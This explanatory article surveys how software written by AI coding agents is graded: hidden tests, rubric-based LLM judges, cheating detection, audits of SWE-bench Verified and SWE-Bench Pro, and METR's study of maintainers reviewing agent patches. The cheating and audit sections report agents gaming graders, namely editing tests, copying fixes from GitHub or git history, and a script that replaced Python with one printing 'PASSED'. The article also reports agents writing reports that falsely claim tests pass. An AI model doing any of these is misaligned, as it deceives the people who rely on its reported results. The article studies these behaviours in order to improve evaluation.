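# Grading the correctness and code quality of software written by AI agents

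## What is graded, and by which signals

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on software through tools. It searches a codebase, reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the output of each step to choose the next one. Developers give these agents bug reports, feature requests and sometimes whole projects, and someone must then judge the results. An experienced engineer can do that by reading the code, but this is slow and expensive, and a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) may need thousands of verdicts, so most grading is automated. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that checking solutions is now harder than writing them, because models easily produce sophisticated candidates and reliable verification has not kept up.

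Graders commonly use three automated signals: the results of tests run on the software, a language model's review of the work against written rules, and signs that the agent copied its solution or cheated.

### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose a user tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a project's failing tests. According to *How Claude Code works*, the agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and rerun the tests. It writes every message, tool use and result to a file as it goes.

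An attempt is one run of an agent on one task, ending in the work that a grader assesses. The same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators usually run several per task. Each attempt leaves up to three things to grade. The patch is the set of changes the agent made to an existing codebase. Developers propose merging a patch by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers accept it or ask for changes. The log records the agent's actions. The final report is the message in which the agent tells the user what it did.

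An agent's report, its log and its patch can be inconsistent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a booking when the database may hold no reservation. The software equivalent is a report that all tests pass when the log contains no passing run. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, has a category for this. Many benchmarks ignore the report and grade only the patch. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Surge AI, grades the report, the log and the patch.

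Tasks often come with a reference solution, also called the gold patch. This is a solution known to be good, usually a change that a human wrote and the project merged. It proves that the task is solvable and lets the benchmark's makers check that their grader accepts at least one correct answer, though other good answers may look quite different.

### Correctness and code quality

Take an invented online shop that charges 5 euros for shipping and waives the fee on large orders. A customer reports that an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free but does not. The code reads:

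```python
FREE_SHIPPING_MINIMUM = 50

def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > FREE_SHIPPING_MINIMUM:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The reference solution changes one character's worth of logic, from `>` to `>=`. An agent submits this instead:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total == 50:
        return 0
    if total > FREE_SHIPPING_MINIMUM:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Both versions charge the same fee for every possible order, so the agent's patch is correct, but it is poorly written because the number 50 now appears in two places. If the shop raises its minimum to 60, orders of exactly 50 euros will still ship free, while orders of exactly 60 will pay for shipping. Suppose the agent also reformatted three unrelated files and added a test for an 80-euro order. That test passes on the old, broken code too, so it would not catch the bug if it returned.

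Correctness means that the software does what the user asked and breaks nothing that worked before. Code quality covers how readable the change is, how well it fits the codebase, whether it stays within the scope of the request, and whether its tests are useful. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Maintainers in the study could reject a patch for failures of correctness (not resolving the issue or breaking other code) or of quality (being verbose or ignoring the project's standards).

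*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the company Cognition, separates six questions: does the patch solve the problem, does it break anything, does it pass the project's build and style checks, do the agent's own tests capture the desired behaviour, does the patch change only what it must, and is the code readable and consistent with the project's conventions? METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) counted missing documentation as a separate kind of failure.

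The line between correctness and quality is not always clear. Heiner and colleagues mention a password manager that has every requested feature but displays the saved passwords in plain text, because the request didn't say to hide them. Whether the program is incorrect or merely bad depends on which unwritten requirements a grader counts as part of the request, and human engineers disagree about that too.

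### Running tests

In test-based grading, a program applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository, adds the test files, runs them and records which pass. Hidden tests, which the agent is not meant to see, check the software's behaviour. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the usual two sets of tests, as used in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once someone has fixed the issue. Regression tests, the second set, pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch has not broken anything else. For the shop, the first set would check that `shipping_fee(50)` returns 0, and a regression test would check that shipping for a 20-euro order still costs 5.

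Running tests is fast, inexpensive and repeatable, but it checks only behaviour, and only on the inputs that the tests try. The duplicated 50, the reformatted files and the useless new test do not affect the result. Automated tools such as linters (which check style) and type checkers catch some quality problems, but none that require judging whether a design makes sense. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews the full logs of coding agents, lists other problems that formal checks usually miss, including disobeyed instructions, misleading validation, unsafe tool use and partly met requirements.

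Tests can also require details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI describes a task taken from the Python tool pylint whose hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. An agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before any test has checked what its code does.

### Review by a language model

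An LLM judge is a language model that reads, and sometimes runs, an agent's work and gives verdicts on it. It usually works from a rubric, a list of written criteria that are each judged separately. A rubric for the shop patch could require that the code use the named minimum instead of repeating its value, and that the patch leave unrelated files alone. Some rubrics include gating criteria, which Lu and colleagues call blockers. An attempt that fails any gating criterion fails as a whole.

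Such a review can cover most of what tests miss. A judge that receives the log and the final report can also check whether the agent described its work honestly. The sudo L7 judge gets both, along with the output of any tests, and can run the code. But a judge can't guarantee a correct verdict, because its verdict may change from one run to the next and it can misread the evidence. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a criterion required the agent to merge similar tests into a single test that runs over many inputs. The judge found some tests in that form, overlooked the repetitive ones beside them, and marked the criterion as met.

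The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges are too lenient or too harsh. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models given precise task descriptions and correct implementations frequently said the code violated its requirements, and more elaborate prompts could make this worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that model-based graders lean towards accepting, and that researchers have got LLM judges to approve an answer consisting of a single colon. The survey concludes that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a test suite or a model. This seems right, and it means that a judge's error rate on one rubric is weak evidence about its error rate on another.

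### Detecting copying and cheating

Cheating, also called reward hacking in the literature, is satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended. An agent might edit the tests, change the test runner's settings so that failing tests never run, or write code that handles only the inputs it expects the tests to use. Copying is the form of cheating in which the agent takes an existing solution instead of working one out. In METR's 2025 study, agents found the human's original pull request on GitHub several times, and METR excluded those runs. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history (the repository's record of past changes) from earlier attempts.

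Tests do not expose any of this copying because they grade only the final state of the repository, as the Qwen Team points out. A detector therefore uses the log as well as the patch. *FrogNano* does this in stages. If the agent ran a command that opens potentially revealing git history, the attempt is only inspected more closely, because engineers also read history for legitimate reasons. The attempt is judged to be cheating if the agent read the actual upstream fix through a hidden channel and its patch reflects what it read. A flagged attempt, one that a detector or auditor has marked as suspected cheating, can therefore be innocent.

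A match between the patch and the reference solution does not prove copying either. In the shop example, every competent engineer would write `>=`, so an honest attempt would match the reference exactly. A long patch with the same odd variable names as the reference is better evidence of copying.

Logs cannot reveal contamination, which means that a task or its solution was in the model's training data. A contaminated model can write out the fix from memory without running any suspicious commands. OpenAI compares this to students seeing exam questions beforehand. They may not have memorised the answers, but they will do better than students who had not seen the questions. Investigators have to look for contamination by questioning the model, for instance by checking whether it can reproduce a gold patch it should never have seen. A clean result from any of these checks is no evidence that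 the software works, since an honest attempt can be wrong.

### False accepts and false rejects

Every grader makes two kinds of error. The table sorts 100 invented attempts, of which 40 deserve to pass.

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Work should pass** (40) | Correct accept: 38 | False reject: 2 |
| **Work should fail** (60) | False accept: 6 | Correct reject: 54 |

A false accept occurs when the grader passes work that should fail, and a false reject occurs when it fails work that should pass. Most papers use the terms false positive and false negative for these errors. The terms are reversed for a cheating detector, because a positive there means suspected cheating. If the detector wrongly flags an honest attempt and the grading scheme then fails it, the detector's false positive causes a false reject.

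The reported score here is 44%, but the true score is 40%. The grader wrongly passes six bad attempts and wrongly fails two good ones, and these errors partly cancel in the score. With six errors of each kind, the score would have been exactly right even though 12 attempts got the wrong grade. The grader passes 10% of the bad attempts (6 of 60), but almost 14% of the attempts it passes are bad (6 of 44). Both figures are loosely called the false positive rate, so it matters which one a study reports.

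Whether a grader is right to pass a patch depends on the standard for what should pass. Passing the shop patch is right if the standard is correctness, but probably a false accept if the standard is whether a maintainer would merge it. Copying raises a similar question, because a copied patch may be flawless software. The Qwen Team treats cheating as a special case of the false accept, which makes sense if the grade is meant to measure what the agent can do, but less sense if someone only wants a working shop.

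Human judgment usually supplies the standard, but it is not perfectly consistent. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This is hard to achieve for long attempts, whose logs the *AgentLens* team found exhausting and error-prone to read. From informal trials, the team had the impression that an LLM judge agreed with the human annotators at least as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

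### When a score becomes a reward or a reason to release

A wrong grade in a one-off comparison of models misleads its readers, but a wrong grade in training affects what the model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task several times, and an automatic grader gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that earned more than the group's average. False accepts therefore reinforce bad work, and false rejects discourage good work.

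If the errors fall at random, their effect is easy to calculate. Write *a* for the share of bad work that the grader accepts and *r* for the share of good work that it rejects. Good work earns 1 − *r* on average and bad work earns *a*, so the difference that training can learn from is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *r*.

For the grader in the table, *J* = 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the model should learn somewhat more slowly than from a perfect grader. At *J* = 0 the reward carries no information, and below zero it pushes the model towards bad work. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

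Grading errors are far more harmful when a model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which the survey describes, the grader wrongly accepted answers to arithmetic tasks if they contained the trigger "python". The trained model solved only 0.6% of the tasks on the first try, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean grader. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because the model did not learn to exploit it. Rewarding a coding agent for cheating is an error of the same kind, because a reward for downloading the fix in one task encourages the agent to look for a fix to download in the next.

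Ordinary gaps in a test suite fall somewhere in between. They are tied to particular tasks and recur on every attempt, so they do not average out. Even so, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on such tests for 400 steps and found only a bounded average effect on tasks outside the training set. A stronger model trained for longer might find more to exploit.

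OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that scores also inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what safeguards a model's capabilities require. False accepts make a model look more useful than it is, which customers discover later. But false rejects are more dangerous when the question is whether a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards, because they make it look less capable than it is.

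## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: hidden tests as the whole grade

The simplest grading schemes use only tests. In SWE-bench and the benchmarks derived from it, a patch that passes every hidden test gets full credit, and any other patch gets none. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. AI companies have since mostly reported scores on two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for fairness, and Pro is a newer collection of longer tasks, 731 of them public.

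### From a GitHub issue to a grade

Each SWE-bench task comes from a merged pull request. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 of these and kept those that resolved a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. They split each pull request into a test patch (the changes to test files) and a reference solution (everything else), then ran the tests on the old code with and without the reference solution. Tests that failed without it and passed with it became the task's fail-to-pass tests. The regression tests, which passed both times, became its pass-to-pass tests.

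The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. When the agent finishes, the grading program applies the test patch and then the agent's patch to a clean copy of that repository. It runs the test files that the original pull request changed and looks up the result of each listed test in the output.

Every test on both lists must pass, and a test that is missing from the output counts as a failure. A patch that fixes half of the bug therefore scores zero, as does one that fixes all of it but breaks an older feature. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that both are graded the same as an attempt that produced no valid patch.

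The median task has 51 tests of existing behaviour, but about 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. For those tasks, the verdict on whether the agent fixed the issue depends on a single test, which a developer wrote to accompany one particular fix.

SWE-Bench Pro uses the same procedure on larger changes. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, and many add features, so the hidden tests call functions that did not exist before. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to prevent the resulting false rejects by having human writers add a list of requirements to each task and, where the tests needed it, an interface section naming the expected classes and functions. They also ran the reference solution several times to find flaky tests, whose results vary from run to run, and removed tests that reviewers considered irrelevant or too broad.

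### The case for tests alone

Grading by tests takes computer time but no expert's time, and building the tasks can also be cheap. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a system of agents that turned 671 GitHub issues into 269 valid tasks for an average of 4.5 US cents each. The system grades by the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, and these grades agreed with manual inspection in every case.

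The results are also repeatable. Graders run the tests in containers, which are isolated copies of a fixed software environment, so two laboratories that grade the same patch should get the same result and can settle a dispute by rerunning the tests.

Persuasive wording doesn't change the test results either. An agent can write a confident report and fill its code with comments about how thorough the fix is, but `shipping_fee(50)` still returns 0 or 5. LLM judges are less robust, and one approved an answer that consisted of a single colon. Developers can also use the tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model may need many thousands of verdicts.

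These advantages come from running tests, whatever the tests check. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm that their own change works, and their colleagues can also read the code. A benchmark uses those tests to separate every correct solution from every incorrect one, which is harder.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a response to unfair tests in SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% because the description was too vague. In one task, the issue describes a scikit-learn function that ignores its `copy` argument, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with specific text, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the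 agent can't see.

OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers reported a severe problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. The best score for OpenAI's model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Epoch AI, a research institute, judged the remaining error rate relatively low.

The February 2026 audit made that hard to maintain. OpenAI selected the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one independently. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

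| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. An agent that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. Models do pass some of the flawed tasks, partly because they have seen the fixes in training, so a further rise in scores could easily have come from better guessing or recall.

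The selection also meant that the audit could find tests that are too strict but would miss tests that are too weak, because OpenAI did not examine the tasks that models pass. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI retracted that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when it published an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents inspected the repositories and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task,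 and they classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

The reviews differed most on weak tests. Engineers named these as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals exclude any flaws in those tasks.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for each task, so outsiders cannot check the individual verdicts. He argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including the unstated requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. This is reasonable, since a developer who knows only that 30% of tasks are broken can't recompute a score that excludes those tasks.

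### How each flaw leads to a wrong grade

OpenAI sorted the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts.

Overly strict tests cause false rejects by accepting only one of several valid solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year, but the hidden test also requires the field to return exactly the string `"0-0-0"`. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude one form of this problem, in which tests call functions that the fix itself introduces, but they missed the pylint task with its unmentioned `get_annotation` function.

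Underspecified prompts also cause false rejects, because the tests enforce requirements that the agent could not reasonably have inferred. One Verified task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Low-coverage tests cause false accepts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the flipt project in which the agent has to build a cache, a store that keeps data for quick reuse. The tests cover only failure cases, so an agent could pass with a save function that does nothing and a retrieval function that always reports failure.

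A misleading prompt describes behaviour that the tests reject. In a task from the webclients project, the instructions specify that a function takes an `Element`, a single part of a web page, but the hidden test gives it a `Document`, the whole page. An agent that follows the instructions can fail, which is a false reject. The contradiction could also produce a false accept if an agent ignored the stated interface and happened to write code that passes the test.

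These four types do not cover errors in the program that runs the tests and reads their output. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-bench's log parser misidentified tests whose output ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting the parser changed the test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed.

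In SWE-Bench Pro, the grading program sometimes could not add its hidden tests because the agent had edited a supporting file that the tests also needed to change. In one flipt task, every correct patch had to edit that file. Dan and colleagues counted 44 runs that failed this way, and none after they repaired the program. The old program also ran the tests in the environment the agent had just used, so a script that changed no source code but replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED" received full credit. The repaired version applies the patch to a fresh container.

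### Strengthening weak tests

Finding a false accept requires an input on which the accepted patch misbehaves. UTBoost looks for such inputs by having a language model write additional tests and running them on both the reference solution and the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers inspect the case. In one task, the agent had to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test has missing values in both x and y. A patch that passed it crashes on the new test, in which only x has missing values.

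Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 patches accepted on those tasks were wrong. Including patches accepted because of the log reader's errors, they counted 345 wrongly accepted patches across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of SWE-bench.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to UTBoost, adds tests in two steps. It first generates tests for lines of code near the fix that the existing tests never run. Then a language model writes deliberately faulty patches that still pass, and the system generates tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches, almost 20%, from the 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. On the same patches, UTBoost's tests caught errors in 10 tasks and the new ones in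 251, so the number of known weak tests evidently depends on how thoroughly people look for them.

Stronger tests can wrongly reject correct patches. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too specific to the reference solution, and they corrected them by hand. Excluding these tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%, which is the safer figure.

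Even some of the remaining rejections are open to dispute. In the paper's main example, patches must resolve an issue by changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches do not, so they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so an auditor could decide either that the test sensibly checks an edge case or that it adds an unstated requirement.

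Other weaknesses come from what the tests cover. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) found that SWE-bench overestimates performance because it skips test files that the original pull request did not modify, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a related case from Django, where the tests check the output of `escape()` but not the code that uses this output to process web addresses. A patch that fixes the output but not that code gets full credit.

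### Loosening strict tests

False rejects are harder to demonstrate than false accepts, because a patch that fails the tests may simply be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu gave two LLM judges each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task as too strict only if both judges said no. Among tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be either too strict or fair, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

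The flagged tasks might just be difficult, so Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests on flagged Verified tasks, and had a language model loosen the test requirements that the issue did not specify. Each loosened test still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on the reference solution. With the loosened tests, 61% of the patches passed.

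Some of these patches would have passed any weaker test. To measure this, the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches there passed too. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The loosened tests for flagged tasks can also accept wrong answers. One of them requires a path to the tool pylint and now accepts the made-up location `/tmp/pylint`. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of failed patches on flagged tasks that the original tests wrongly rejected.

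Stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 agents on Verified by an average of 14.6 percentage points. If every patch that passed the loosened tests were correct, the median top-30 submission would gain 45 tasks, or 9 points. Together, the two corrections would lower a typical leading agent's score by about 6 points but change almost a quarter of its individual grades. Both estimates are probably too high, and the two top-30 lists may not contain the same agents. But the calculation suggests that false accepts and false rejects partly cancel in a real benchmark's score, as they did in the invented example of 100 attempts. Training doesn't benefit from this cancellation because it depends on the individual grades.

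### Repairing the instructions instead

Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro differently. Their team includes staff of Scale AI, which made the benchmark. They added missing requirements to the instructions and left the hidden tests almost entirely unchanged. For every edited instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text. The team accepted the edit only if that solution passed. When the tests themselves were at fault, the team usually discarded the task.

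| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated test requirement | 119 | 22 | False rejects |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | False rejects |
| Fault in the grading program or environment | 228 | 19 | False rejects |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 | False accepts |
| Instructions reveal the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

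The team changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the 480, the team changed only grading files, for instance to stop a script from running unrelated tests. Many of these tasks may have produced correct grades before the changes.

Some repairs had a clear effect. A task from the security scanner vuls required agents to list an application as "Sample", but the instructions led them to report "Sample.app". No agent had solved it in the earlier runs. After the team added a sentence about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems it tested solved the task.

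On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, so most of the strongest agents' apparent failures had come from faults in the benchmark. However, the instructions now contain details that a real bug report would often omit, so the benchmark tests less of an agent's ability to work out what a user wants. The score may well also include false accepts that nobody has looked for. The team found insufficient tests in only 34 tasks, but when Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

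### Writing tests for the purpose of grading

After its second audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models. DeepSWE, which Huang and colleagues at Datacurve published in July 2026, takes this approach. Its tests check behaviour and were written for the benchmark, whereas SWE-bench reuses tests from old pull requests. For the online shop, a behavioural test might place an order of 50 euros and check the customer's total. It would accept a patch that renamed `shipping_fee` or moved the rule to another file, while a test that calls `shipping_fee` directly would reject both.

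Purpose-written tests need auditing as well. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, reports an audit that fed corrupted outputs to the official tests of other benchmarks. The tests accepted defective work in 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and in 3 of 70 tasks in its scientific counterpart, TB-Science. One grader for a genetics task left wrongly named genes out of its precision calculation, so an agent could name any number of wrong genes without losing points.

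False rejects can be more common than false accepts. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders of its own test suite, of which 24 caused false rejects and 2 caused false accepts. In all but one case, the model was blamed first. The mistake is easy to make because a failed test looks the same whether the patch or the test is at fault.

Checking a test suite against only the reference solution misses most of these problems, since the reference usually passes. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a better check, which runs each suite against a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones for the same issue. A suite is too strict if it rejects correct patches and too weak if it accepts incorrect ones. This method still requires someone to decide which patches are correct.

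Testing more inputs can expose an incomplete fix, clearer instructions can state a hidden requirement, and a fresh container can undo tampering with the test program. But when an issue doesn't specify the right behaviour, as with the numeric password, a person has to choose it before a test can enforce it. However good the tests are, they also don't show whether the agent copied the fix or whether a maintainer would want to merge the code.

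## METR's review study: would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

In a March 2026 study by METR, four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, much as they would review ordinary pull requests. They would have merged only about two in five of the patches that had passed the hidden tests.

### How METR ran the reviews

METR took the patches from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the test framework pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the models passed those tasks at about the same rate as the full 500. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated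 highly.

Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and the maintainers saw them only in a pilot and a later check. For the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

The reviews took place on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories in their historical state. METR removed stray debugging files from the patches and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each one. This blinding matters because people review code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers usually gave no reason for closing or flagging such work. When they did, the reasons ranged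 from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-written. METR's reviewers could still have guessed which patches came from an AI, since AI code has recognisable patterns and they might have remembered a human patch that their project had merged.

Each maintainer either accepted a patch or requested changes. For each rejection, they gave one main reason: a failure of core functionality, damage to other code, or poor code quality. The online shop's duplicated 50 would count as poor code quality. The maintainers also estimated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

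### Adjusting for maintainers who reject merged code

METR mixed 47 reference solutions into the reviews. All of them pass the hidden tests, and the projects had merged them months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 (68%).

On average, the maintainers rated the reference solutions 90% of the way to mergeable, even though they rejected some of them. METR takes this as a sign that the last details are a matter of personal judgment. Some rejections may also be due to lost context because, as OpenAI points out, pull requests often grow out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. A project's standards can also change over time.

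To allow for this, METR divides the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, which it calls the golden baseline. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 58 of its patches pass the tests, and maintainers accept 23 of those. The raw gap between the two scores is 35 points. Dividing 23 by 0.68 raises the maintainers' score to 33.8 and narrows the gap to 24.2 points. The test score stays at 58 because every reference solution passes the tests.

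The division gives the true share of mergeable patches only if maintainers accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging and none of the others. If they also accepted a tenth of the patches that pass the tests but don't deserve merging, only about 30 of the agent's patches would deserve merging, and the gap would be 28 points. The adjusted scores could also be too low, because maintainers may have recognised some reference solutions and approved them with little scrutiny, which would make the 68% too high.

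The baseline is also imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for 32 out of 47 runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap in the example between 15 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap remains at both ends of the interval, but a figure like 24.2 makes its size look more certain than it is.

### The gap, and whether it is growing

The example uses rounded versions of METR's averages. Across the five models, the test score exceeded the maintainers' acceptance rate by 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 points after. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjusted averages imply a slightly lower share, about 42%.

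A more lenient standard made little difference. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the effect of the project's standards can't be separated from that of the reviewer's own strictness.

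METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to complete tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Excluding GPT-5, which was not the best model at its release, reduces the difference to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap shrank in scikit-learn. Five models released over little more than a year are too few to establish a trend.

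### Why maintainers rejected patches

The mix of rejection reasons changed from one Claude model to the next:

| Newer model compared with its predecessor | Patches passing the tests | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after 3.5 Sonnet | 30 → 51 | Many more acceptable patches, but also more rejections for core functionality |
| Claude Opus 4, after 3.7 Sonnet | 51 → 60 | Few more acceptable patches; many that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems |
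| Claude Sonnet 4.5, after Opus 4 | 60 → 63 | Mostly better code quality |

GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, about as many as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse. A developer comparing the three models only by test score would have missed this difference.

Patches that maintainers reject for core functionality or broken code are false accepts by the tests, even if correctness is the only standard. Stronger tests, like those of SWE-ABS, could catch some of them. Adding tests would not catch the patches rejected for quality, so training on test results alone is risky. The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 shows that the test score can improve while the number of mergeable patches hardly changes.

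### What METR's conditions did to the verdicts

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor told to "use the existing constant" makes the change and usually gets the patch merged. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

It is hard to say how much feedback would have helped. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests by agents and found no visible round of feedback, and no commits by reviewers, in 79.1% of them. However, developers may have revised the work with the agent before opening the pull request, and a sample of merged work can't show how many rejected patches were close to acceptable. Feedback also sometimes fails. Microsoft's .NET team describes closing a cryptography change after GitHub's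 Copilot agent had made more than 20 commits and received several rounds of comments.

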